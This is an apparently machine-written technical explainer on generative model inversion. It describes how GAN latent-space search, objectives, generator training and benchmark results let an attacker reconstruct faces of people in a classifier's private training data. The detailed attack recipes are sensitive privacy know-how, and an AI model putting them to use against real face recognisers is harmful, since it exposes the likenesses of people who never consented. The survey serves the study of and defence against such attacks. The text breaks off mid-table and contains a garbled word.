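# Generative model inversion: searching a GAN's latent space for images that a classifier assigns to a chosen class

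## Inverting a classifier, and why searching over pixels fails

Generative model inversion is a privacy attack on image classifiers. The attacker picks one class of a trained classifier, for instance one person in a face-recognition system, and searches the possible outputs of an image generator for a picture that the classifier assigns to that class. If the search goes well, the picture looks like the person, even though the attacker has no photograph of them. The classifier under attack is the *target classifier*, and its training images are the *private data*. The picture that the search returns is a *reconstruction*, whether or not it resembles anything in the private data. The attack matters because model owners tend to release a model and withhold its training data, assuming the data will then stay secret, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*.

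### Running a classifier backwards

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier is a function with adjustable weights that turns this list into one number per class, the *logit*. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so a last step named *softmax* converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

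$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result.

Inversion adjusts an image until a classifier gives the chosen class a high probability, keeping the weights fixed rather than adjusting them to fit a fixed set of images, as training does. Many different images produce the same probabilities, so no function can recover one original image from the probabilities, and the attacker has to search.

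How well the search can work depends on the attacker's access to the classifier. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how slightly brightening each pixel would change the class probability. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit images and read the output scores. With *label-only* access, the attacker gets only the name of the top class.

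Most of the research assumes white-box access. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) established the usual setup, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights and picks a class. The attacker has no private images but does have *public data*, meaning images of the same general kind, which for a face recogniser could be faces from the internet. In the experiments, no person appears in both the public and the private data, so the attacker can learn from the public images what faces look like in general, but nothing specific about the target.

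### The early attacks

The first model inversion attack, described by Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), targeted a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, from background facts and markers in two genes. The attacker knows the patient's actual dose and some of the background facts, and tries to infer a marker. One of the genes comes in only three combinations, so the attacker can run the model on each one and weigh it by how closely the predicted dose matches the real one and how common that combination is. This predicted the markers up to 22% more accurately than guessing from population frequencies, and only about 5% less accurately than a regression model built for the purpose. It was also about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, which suggests that the model leaked some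 information specific to those patients.

Trying every value is infeasible for images. The face images that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* had 10,304 pixels each. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 3,100 digits. They therefore used gradient descent instead. Starting from an all-black image $x$, their algorithm repeatedly adjusted every pixel slightly in the direction that lowered $1 - p_c(x)$. The private data were grayscale photographs of 40 people, seven per person.

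"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" tested an attack on three classifiers: softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, and two neural networks with one and two hidden layers. Online workers tried to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs, or to say that the person was absent. They answered correctly 75% of the time for softmax regression, compared with just under 20% expected from guessing. The one-layer network yielded only a faint outline of a face and the two-layer network a blur, although both were more accurate classifiers than softmax regression.

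A little algebra shows why the simplest model was so easy to invert. In softmax regression each class has a weight vector $w_k$ with one entry per pixel, and the gradient that the search follows is

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

(Descent on $1-p_c$ moves in the same direction.) So the search adds the chosen class's weights to the image and subtracts an average of all the classes' weights. Training builds the chosen class's weights by adding multiples of that person's photographs and subtracting multiples of other people's. If the weights started near zero, the reconstruction is close to a weighted blend of the training photographs, which looks like the person when theYclass has a few well-aligned portraits. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) is consistent with this. It repeated the 2015 attack on the same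 face collection at successive stages of training, and the reconstruction grew more like the training photographs.

In a network with hidden layers, the weights no longer correspond directly to photographs. Even for the two-layer network, Fredrikson and colleagues had to apply a denoising and a sharpening filter after every step of the search, which crudely built in some knowledge of what photographs look like. In the same experiments, black-box access meant estimating the gradient from scores alone, which takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 per step. At 70 milliseconds a query, one step takes about 24 minutes, and a full reconstruction from either shallow network would have taken 50 to 80 days.

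### What happens on deep networks

Three collections of face photographs recur in the later experiments. CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities. FaceScrub contains named photographs of 530 well-known people and often serves as private data. FFHQ contains 70,000 unnamed, high-resolution portraits from Flickr and often serves as public data.

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2015 pixel search against three deep face recognisers (VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe), each with 1,000 people from CelebA as its classes. They then counted how often an evaluation classifier, a second network that recognises the same people, ranked the chosen person among its top five classes. This top-five attack accuracy was 0% for VGG16 and 1% for each of the other two. Picking five names out of 1,000 at random would succeed 0.5% of the time, so the search had recovered essentially nothing. On chest X-rays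 with seven disease classes it scored 14%, which is also chance level. It clearly beat chance only on handwritten digits, with five classes and a small network, where it scored 40%.

Yet the target classifiers assigned the meaningless patterns to the chosen people, so the search had largely met its objective. The failure therefore cannot be mainly due to gradient descent on a neural network getting stuck in a poor local minimum, which is one of two explanations that Zhang and colleagues offer. That may happen, but a better optimiser would presumably have found patterns with even higher scores.

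The other explanation is that the problem is *ill-posed*, meaning it has far too many solutions. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, and the classifier returns 1,000 logits. If the classifier is linear, the pixels can change in at least 11,288 independent directions without changing any logit, and roughly the same is true of a deep network for small changes around any given image. The search only needs the chosen class's logit to exceed the rest, which is a looser condition than matching all the logits. Faces are a tiny fraction of the images that meet this condition, and the class score does not steer the search towards them.

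Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that classifiers confidently label many images that people can't recognize. They repeatedly mutated images at random, keeping those a classifier scored highest. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier gave at least 99.99% confidence to images that looked like static. Mutating individual pixels worked less well on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, exceeding 99% confidence for only 45 classes. A method that drew regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across all the classes, but people would not have identified the objects without the labels.

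Separate runs produced different patterns for the same class, so one classifier can be fooled in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier needs only the features that separate a class from the others, not all of its features. For example, their image for the class "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water but did not show a starfish.

An obvious remedy is to penalize images that do not look natural. Wen and colleagues compared several such attempts on a VGG16 trained on CelebA, with private datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images as another network represents them. A lower FID means the reconstructions as a group are closer to the private data.

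| Search | Help beyond the class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, 2015 method | none | 335–366 |
| Pixels, DeepDream | penalties on roughness and on large pixel values | 298–370 |
| Pixels, DeepInversion | match to image statistics stored in the classifier | 235–287 |
| Generator, Zhang and colleagues | a generator trained on public images | 93–117 |

Hand-written smoothness rules barely helped, because many smooth images are not faces. Using the statistics stored inside the classifier worked somewhat better, but the large gain came from using a model trained on real images.

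### Three different goals

An attacker might want to recover a particular training image, the typical look of a class, or any input that gets the label, and descriptions of model inversion often conflate these goals. Pixel search on a deep network achieves only the third. Generative inversion aims for the second, and the literature disagrees about whether to claim more. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write in their survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* that inversion lets an attacker "fully reconstruct the training samples". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, holds that inversion produces images similar in meaning to the training set and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. Another survey, *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), takes the middle position that attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the data.

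The NIST view is better supported for attacks that maximise a class score. The score rewards any feature that marks an image as belonging to the class, and it does not depend on how closely the image matches a particular photograph. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that if all the images in a class show one person, the features they share are that person's appearance, so a reconstruction may resemble every photograph of them, including those in the private data. They add that the features shared by a class as varied as "animals" do not look like anything in particular.

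Haim and colleagues did recover actual training images, but by another route. For certain simple networks, long training drives the weights $\theta$ towards a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training image:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $x_i$ a training image, $y_i$ its label (+1 or −1) and $\lambda_i$ a non-negative coefficient. The attacker knows $\theta$ and solves for the images. This method recovered many recognisable training images from small two-class networks trained on 500 pictures, though the theory covers only the images nearest the boundary between the classes. Haim and colleagues also ran ordinary model inversion on the same networks. The 40,000 reconstructions, made from different starting points and settings, mostly converged on a few similar blurs, probably the class averages.

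The distinction may be little comfort to people whose photographs were used to train a face recogniser. If someone agreed to that use and an attacker can then generate an image of their face, they have lost some privacy even if no single photograph leaked.

### Searching a generator instead

To get from "any input with the label" to the look of the class, the attacker needs a way to stay among realistic images. The usual tool is a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced. It consists of two neural networks. The *generator* $G$ turns a list of random numbers, the *latent vector* $z$, into an image $G(z)$. The *discriminator* $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training images and not from the generator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter who has to learn to make money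 that nobody can tell from the real thing. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) writes the contest as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random latent vectors. Suppose the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1. The value is then $\log 0.9 + \log 0.9 = -0.21$. If the generator improves until its images get 0.5, the value falls to $\log 0.9 + \log 0.5 = -0.80$. Training alternates between the two networks, with updates to the discriminator that raise the value and updates to the generator that lower it.

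After training on public faces, the generator turns most latent vectors into something like a face. The attacker can then search over $z$, typically a few hundred numbers at most, instead of over pixels, passing each candidate $G(z)$ to the target classifier. The gradient runs back through the classifier and then the generator, so the search still works by small steps, but each step changes a face into a slightly different face. Zhang and colleagues used this search with an objective combining a class score and a realism score. On the three face recognisers where pixel search had reached 0%, 1% and 1%, their top-five attack accuracy was 53%, 72% and 76%.

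## The objective: a class score plus a realism score

Zhang and colleagues named their attack *generative model inversion*, or GMI, and many later attacks are variations on it. In the first stage, the attacker trains a GAN on public images. In the second, the attacker freezes the GAN and searches for the latent vector $z$ that minimises

$$L(z) = -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C(G(z))$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated image, $C(G(z))$ is the probability the target classifier gives it for the chosen class, and $D(G(z))$ is the discriminator's score for how real it looks. The *class loss* is $-\log C(G(z))$ and the *realism term* is $-D(G(z))$; papers also call them the identity loss and the prior loss. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the class loss relative to the realism term. Fang and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the realism term instead, so a $\lambda$ of 100 in GMI corresponds to 0.01 in their notation.

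### Where the two terms came from

Neither term began as part of a privacy attack. The class loss has a forerunner in *feature visualisation*, in which researchers search for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, to see what the neuron responds to. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, moved this search from the pixels to the input of a generator. They maximised

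$$\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of neuron $h$, $y$ is the generator's input, and a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.005$) keeps $y$ from growing. If $h$ is the output neuron for a class, this is already inversion through a generator, though the aim was to understand networks and not to expose anyone's data.

The resulting images looked almost real. The generator was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs mostly of objects, yet it also produced convincing scenes for a network that classifies places. This suggests that an attack might work even if the generator was not trained on the private classes. However, a neuron's activation did not correlate with how recognisable its image was, so a higher class score does not necessarily mean a better reconstruction.

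The realism term comes from *inpainting*, the task of filling holes in a photograph. In *Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) trained a GAN on intact photographs and then searched its 100 latent numbers for an image that matched the pixels around the hole. They added a "prior loss", $0.003 \log(1 - D(G(z)))$, which falls as the discriminator assigns a higher probability that the image is real. Without it, some searches ended on implausible faces. Replacing the match to the visible pixels with a class loss gives GMI's objective in outline. *Semantic Image Inpainting Through Improved Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) had already taken its prior loss from a Wasserstein GAN, the kind that GMI uses.

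Two other groups used generators for model inversion in 2019, slightly before GMI. In *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks*, Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm (2019) searched a GAN's latent space for an image that minimised the class loss plus a penalty on the size of $z$, with no discriminator term. They attacked small networks that recognised six of the ten digits or five of ten kinds of clothing. Searching over pixels produced only noise, while searching the latent space produced recognisable digits, shirts and shoes. The penalty on $z$ made no visible difference.

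They argue that the search can move between classes because a generator maps a connected latent space to images, so it cannot jump from a 3 to an 8 without producing something in between. A gradient search can follow these in-between images from one class to the other, although people who train GANs usually regard them as a defect. If the two kinds of image are at least $\gamma$ apart in pixel space, and the generator's output moves by at most $\beta$ per unit of latent distance, the path through latent space is at least $\gamma/\beta$ long.

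*Model Inversion Attacks* credits GMI as the first GAN-based attack of this kind, but Basu and colleagues have a fair claim to the basic idea. Their test was easier, because they trained the GAN on all ten digits (together with Arabic numerals) or all ten kinds of clothing, so the attack only had to find classes the GAN had already seen. In GMI's experiments, the generator has to produce a person who appears nowhere in its training images.

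*GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) assumed only black-box access and no public images. It trained a surrogate network to imitate the target classifier's scores and, at the same time, a generator to produce inputs that the surrogate assigned to the chosen class. Against classifiers of handwritten digits, this produced recognisable digits for up to 60% of the labels. When the images in a class varied, the average of the generator's outputs approached the class average, but individual outputs did not converge to any particular image.

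### Stage one: training the generator

GMI uses a *Wasserstein GAN*, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) introduced in *Wasserstein GAN*. Where an ordinary discriminator returns a probability, its replacement here returns any number, with higher numbers for images that look more real. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that this network goes by the name *critic* because its training does not teach it to classify. The two networks compete over

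$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

The critic is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and the generator is trained to close it. If real images average 3 and generated images average 1, the gap is 2.

A critic could widen the gap without limit by scaling up all its scores, so the training has to cap how steeply the scores can change from one image to another. Arjovsky and colleagues did this by clamping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01. With such a cap, the widest possible gap approximates a multiple of the *earth mover's distance*. If each set of images is pictured as a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn the generated heap into the real one, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

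The critic's score keeps a usable gradient even when real and fake images are easy to separate. At that point, an ordinary discriminator's output is close to 0 for every fake, so a small change to the image no longer affects the score. The critic's gradient helps the generator during training, and it should help again in stage two, when the attacker follows it to improve a single image.

Zhang and colleagues added a second goal for the generator, a *diversity loss*. Let $F$ be the part of the target classifier that turns an image into features, just before the final scores. The generator also tries to maximise

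$$L_{\text{div}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

so that the whole of stage one is $\min_G \max_D L_{\text{wgan}} - \lambda_d L_{\text{div}}$, with $\lambda_d = 0.5$. The public images need no labels.

Suppose two latent vectors are 14 apart, which is typical for vectors of 100 random numbers from a standard bell curve. If the features of their images are 7 apart, the ratio is 0.5. If the features are only 0.14 apart, the ratio is 0.01, and moving $z$ hardly changes anything that the classifier responds to. The class loss is then almost flat, so the search has little slope to follow. Ordinary GAN training could plausibly cause this, because a generator can vary its pictures by changing the background and lighting, which a good face recogniser ignores.

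The ratio comes from Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, who used it to stop generators from producing nearly the same output for every latent vector. They showed that it can never exceed the average steepness of the generator along the straight line between the two latent vectors. The same argument works with the classifier's features in place of the image:

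$$\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \lVert \nabla_z F(G(z_t)) \rVert \, dt$$

where $z_t$ runs from one latent vector to the other. Pushing up the left side therefore forces up the right side, which measures how strongly the features react to small changes in $z$.

Putting too much weight on the diversity term makes the images less realistic. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator to turn label maps into photographs, its FID (lower is better) was 85 without the term, 57 with a weight of 8, and 191 with a weight of 20. Computing the diversity loss also requires the target classifier's features, so a GAN trained with it is specific to that classifier. Zhang and colleagues left the loss out to use one GAN in a comparison of many target classifiers, so GMI can evidently run without it.

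### Stage two: one step of the search

The search starts from a latent vector of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. At each step the attacker runs $z$ through the generator to get an image $x$, and runs $x$ through both the target classifier and the critic. On the way back, the classifier and the critic each give a slope for every pixel, and the generator converts the slopes for pixels into slopes for latent numbers:

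$$\nabla_z L = -J^{\top}\left(\nabla_x D(x) + \lambda \nabla_x \log C(x)\right)$$

Each entry of $J$ is the rate at which one pixel changes with one latent number. The search changes only $z$ and keeps the weights of all three networks fixed.

A made-up case with one latent number and two pixels shows what the conversion does. Raising the latent number by 1 would brighten pixel A by 0.3 and darken pixel B by 0.1. The log probability of the class rises by 0.2 per unit of brightness in A and by 0.4 in B. The critic's score falls by 0.5 per unit in A and rises by 1.0 in B. Per unit of the latent number, then,

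- the log probability changes by 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02;
- the critic's score changes by −0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.25.

With $\lambda = 100$, the slope of the objective is 0.25 − 100 × 0.02 = −1.75. A step of size 0.02 moves the latent number up by 0.035, even though the critic's term alone would move it down, because the class loss is multiplied by 100. This makes pixel B slightly darker. A search over individual pixels would have brightened B, since that raises both scores. The generator can only change A and B together, which keeps the search from assembling the meaningless patterns that fool classifiers.

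Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 and ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points, with a step size of 0.02 and momentum of 0.9. They kept the result with the lowest class loss. For handwritten digits, they ran 3,000 steps of size 0.01.

### What a weight of 100 does

Four invented images show how the objective trades the class against realism at this weight.

| Critic's score | Class probability | $-D$ | $-100 \log C$ | Objective |
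|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.02 | −2.0 | 391.2 | 389.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.985 | −1.5 | 1.51 | 0.01 |

The first image is the most realistic but has by far the worst total, because the classifier does not assign it to the chosen person. The third has a better total than the second despite a lower critic score. The critic score determines the order only between the third and fourth, whose class probabilities are nearly equal.

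An extra point from the critic makes up for a drop of 0.01 in the log probability, which lowers the probability by about 1%, for example from 0.90 to 0.891. If critic scores differ by a few points at most, the realism term can therefore decide only between images that have nearly equal class scores. Most of the realism in a reconstruction would then have to come from the generator, which produces mainly faces whatever the critic's score. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) later dropped the discriminator from the search, on the grounds that it pulls images towards the public data.

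The rule for choosing among the five runs also leaves out realism. If the third and fourth images came from different runs, the fourth would score better on the objective, but the attacker would keep the third because 0.99 is higher than 0.985.

### Reading the objective as Bayes' rule

The two-part objective looks like a familiar piece of probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image $x$ given a class $c$ is proportional to $p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$: how likely the class is given the image, times how likely the image is in the first place. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

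$$-\log p(x \mid c) = -\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the class loss. If the realism term represented the second term, GMI would search for the most probable image of the chosen person.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) used this reading to explain feature visualisation with generators. Under this reading, $p(x)$ rules out the unrecognisable images that score highly on $p(c \mid x)$ alone. Zhang and colleagues use the same product in a theorem that connects a classifier's predictive power to its vulnerability.

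This is a sound motivation, but GMI's objective fits it only loosely. After dividing the objective by 100, the two would agree if $\log p(x)$ equalled $D(x)/100$ plus a constant, but the critic's training does not ensure this. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the critic measures distance only up to a scaling factor, which depends on its architecture and the limits on its weights. If another critic ranked images identically but gave scores 100 times as large, the second image in the table would score −39.5 and the third −19.0, so the image with a class probability of 0.90 would now beat the one with 0.99. The balance that a $\lambda$ of 100 sets between class probability and realism therefore depends on the critic's scale.

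Rescaling the critic's score would not turn it into a log probability, because the two can have different shapes. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a critic to separate two bell-shaped clusters of points, one real and one generated, and it converged to a straight line. The log probability of the real cluster instead peaks at the cluster's centre and falls away on both sides. The straight line gives a good direction for moving generated points towards real ones, which is what training a generator requires, but it does not measure how common a point is.

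Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, give a more careful Bayesian account, in which GMI is a special case. They allow the class probability to be raised to a power:

$$q(z) \propto p(z)\, p(c \mid G(z))^{1/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards 0 the prior stops mattering, and as it grows the classifier stops mattering. GMI has $\gamma = 1/\lambda = 0.01$, so it raises the class probability to the hundredth power. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.37, and 0.90 becomes 0.00003. This is like multiplying together the probabilities from a hundred independent classifiers that all give the image the same probability.

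A value of $\gamma$ other than 1 may work better, because classifiers are often over- or underconfident and a prior learned from public images may not suit the private ones. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reports better results with separate weights for the two terms than with the equal weights that Bayes' rule prescribes. But the weight must then be tuned by trial and error, and the result can no longer be described as the most probable image.

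Even the special case differs slightly from GMI. Wang and colleagues write its realism term as $-\log \sigma(D(G(z)))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues use the raw score, and *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) also lists the term that way. The two versions behave differently for images that already look real. When the critic's score rises from 2 to 10, the raw term falls by 8, while the sigmoid version falls by only 0.13.

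GMI also returns only one image per search, whereas Bayes' rule gives a distribution over possible images of the person. Wang and colleagues instead learn a distribution over latent vectors, so an attacker can generate any number of images after one optimisation.

### What GMI recovered

For the three CelebA face recognisers, the evaluation classifier's first choice among 1,000 people was correct for 28% of reconstructions from VGG16, 44% from ResNet-152 and 46% from face.evoLVe. As a control, Zhang and colleagues generated faces with the public-data GAN by minimising only the realism term, without using the target classifier. These faces looked realistic but scored 0%. This rules out the possibility that any sharp face would pass the test, so the information about identity must have come from the target classifier.

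The evaluation classifier correctly identified 96% of ordinary photographs of these people, so it was accurate enough to use for evaluation. It shared an architecture with the face.evoLVe target, which might slightly inflate the result for that target but does not affect the 44% for ResNet-152.

The reconstructions also carried partial information about a person. Separate classifiers checked them for attributes such as glasses, and they matched the target person more often than the control faces did:

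| Attribute | Control | GMI |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 78% | 90% |
| Moustache | 70% | 88% |
| Blond hair | 64% | 78% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 65% | 76% |
| Male | 51% | 74% |
| Young | 61% | 70% |

The control does fairly well on several attributes without access to the target, so the attack's contribution is its improvement over the control, which ranges from 9 to 23 percentage points.

The other two datasets had far fewer classes. For handwritten digits, the target classifier recognized 5 to 9, and the public data contained only 0 to 4, plus extra examples made by blending them. GMI reached 80% attack accuracy on the digits, compared with 40% for pixel search. On chest X-rays it reached 71%, compared with 14%.

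Zhang and colleagues also considered an attacker who already has a damaged photograph of the target, such as a published picture with the face blurred for anonymity. The generator takes this photograph as a second input. For masked photographs, a second critic checks that the filled-in patch matches its surroundings. One mask covered the centre of the face but could leave the mouth visible. The other, shaped like a T, covered all the identifying features. The table gives the attack accuracy, with the control in the first column of numbers.

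| Attacker's starting material | GAN alone | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% | 44% | 46% |
| Blurred photograph | 6% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Photograph, T-shaped mask | 20% | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| Photograph, central mask | 34% | 78% | 80% | 82% |

Pixel search starting from the same damaged photographs never exceeded 14%. The highest figures, around 80%, are partly due to the photograph itself, because the GAN alone got a third of the identities right from what the central mask left visible. Subtracting this GAN-only control gives a fairer measure of what the classifier leaked. For ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, the difference is 43 to 48 percentage points in every row, so access to the classifier helped an attacker with most of a photograph about as much as one with no photograph.

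GMI has not always worked as well for other researchers. Wang and colleagues had no access to the original code, so they wrote their own version and tuned its settings over a range of values. It reached an attack accuracy of 7% against a ResNet trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. They suggest that the data split, the target classifier or the settings could explain the gap. The weight in the objective would be easy to get wrong because it depends on the critic's arbitrary scale, but nobody seems to have tested whether that was the cause.

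In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020), Chen, Kahla and colleagues kept GMI's weight of 100 and 1,500 steps but changed how the GAN was trained and what the search looked for. They thought that GMI's GAN learned too little from the target classifier, and that searching for one image per person ignored how much photographs of a person vary. They averaged accuracy over five reconstructions instead of taking it from the best run, and reported a success rate 150% higher than GMI's. By 2023, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had passed 90% accuracy on the CelebA benchmark, mainly by changing the class loss.

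## The generator: which images it learns from and how closely it is fitted to the target

GMI's generator learns from public images and needs the target classifier only for the diversity loss, which the attacker can leave out. Some later attacks train a new generator for every target and use the target's outputs to steer the training. Others use one downloaded, ready-made generator against any face recogniser. The two approaches differ in how much computation they need, in image quality, and in how well they work when the public images look unlike the private ones.

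### Fitting the generator to one target

KED-MI, the attack by Chen and colleagues, first runs every public image through the target classifier. None of these images shows a private person, but the classifier still returns a probability for each of its $K$ classes. These probabilities, or *soft labels*, indicate which private people the person in the image resembles in the features the classifier uses.

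The discriminator then learns to classify as well as to spot fakes. It has $K+1$ outputs, one for each private class and one for generated images. Its loss is

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x) \log p(k \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) - \mathbb{E}_z \log(1 - D(G(z)))$$

where $T_k(x)$ is the soft label for class $k$, $p(k \mid x)$ is the discriminator's own probability for that class, and $D(x)$ is the sum of its first $K$ probabilities, which is the probability that the image is real. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN contest.

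Suppose there are two private classes and a public image has soft labels of 0.8 and 0.2. If the discriminator returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (for "generated"), the first term is 0.65. If it returns 0.72, 0.18 and 0.1, the first term falls to 0.61. Both outputs give the image a 0.1 probability of being generated, but the second splits the rest between the classes in the same ratio as the target does.

The generator minimises

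$$L_G = \lVert \mathbb{E}_x f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z f(G(z)) \rVert^2 + \lambda_h L_{\text{entropy}}$$

where $f$ is the output of a middle layer of the discriminator. To imitate the soft labels, the discriminator needs features that tell the private people apart, and the generator has to match the average of those features. The entropy term, with a weight of 0.0001, rewards images that get a confident class prediction. Chen and colleagues reason that the target is confident about its private data, so images that resemble the private data should produce confident predictions too.

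"Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks" tests the parts of its method, KED-MI, separately on a VGG16 trained on CelebA, at 64 by 64 pixels. GMI's attack accuracy was 21%. Soft labels raised it to 35%, and adding the entropy term raised it to 43%. KED-MI also searches for a distribution of latent vectors instead of a single one. This change alone gave 47%, and all the parts together gave 72%. Soft labels and the entropy term therefore added 22 percentage points when the search was for a single vector and 25 when it was for a distribution. When the attacker had three different classifiers of the same people and combined their training losses, accuracy rose to 95%.

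*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses in KED-MI. The generator gets class information only through the discriminator, and all classes share one latent space, so the search for one person can pick up another's features. The paper's attack, PLG-MI, gives each class its own search region.

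For each private person, the attacker first ranks all the public images by the target's score for that person and gives the top 30 that person's label. With 1,000 people, this makes 30,000 labelled images. The ranking is relative, so even if no public image scores above 0.02 for someone, that person still gets 30 images. The people in the selected images often share the private person's sex, hair colour and skin tone, but they are visibly different people.

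The attacker then trains a *conditional GAN*, in which both networks receive a label $y$ along with their usual input. The discriminator minimises

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, 1 - D(x, y))] + \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, 1 + D(G(z, y), y))]$$

A real image with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 to this loss, and one with a score above 1 adds nothing. The signs are reversed for generated images, so those with scores below −1 add nothing. Moving the scores of clearly separated images further apart therefore does not reduce the loss.

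The generator's loss uses the target classifier directly:

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[D(G(z, y), y)] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{inv}}(T(A(G(z, y))), y)]$$

Here $T$ is the target, $A$ is a random change such as a crop, a rotation or a shift in colour, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. $L_{\text{inv}}$ is a class loss, the margin between the chosen class's logit and the highest other logit. The full objective combines a realism score with a class score, as GMI's search objective does, but the attacker uses it to adjust the generator's weights. After training, a random $z$ with the label $y$ should already give an image that the target tends to assign to $y$. The search then holds $y$ fixed and changes only $z$.

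When the public and private images both came from CelebA, PLG-MI reached 97% to 100% attack accuracy on three face recognisers, compared with 63% to 74% for KED-MI. This gain is not all due to the generator, because PLG-MI also changed the class loss and applied random transformations during the search. The number of images per label made little difference.

A generator trained in this way also works against other classifiers of the same people. Yuan and colleagues trained one with VGG16 and used it against ResNet-152, with FaceScrub as the public data. It reached 81%, while the generator trained with ResNet-152 reached only 68%. Against VGG16, generators trained with any of the three classifiers scored between 54% and 57%. Training with one classifier and attacking another may even help, since an image that scores well because of a quirk in one network is less likely to score well on a second.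 But a classifier of different people would require a new generator, because the labels refer to particular people.

### One generator for many targets

*Plug & Play Attacks*, or PPA, does not train its generator for the target. It uses a public version of StyleGAN2, a GAN, that was trained on FFHQ and generates portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The attack crops each portrait to its centre and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the target takes. The target's gradients guide the search through one of StyleGAN2's inner latent spaces but do not change the generator's weights.

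PPA reached 93% to 95% against three classifiers trained on FaceScrub, and 73% to 83% against the same three architectures trained on CelebA. Producing 200 candidate images took about five minutes on one GPU. Training such a generator takes far more computation. For one comparison, the same researchers trained a smaller StyleGAN2 on four GPUs, showing it 25 million images. An attacker can skip this training by downloading a finished model.

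The quality of the generator still matters. PPA's accuracy against one FaceScrub classifier fell from 94% to 58% when its generator was replaced with a BigGAN (an older type of GAN) trained on FFHQ with little tuning.

| | KED-MI | PLG-MI | PPA |
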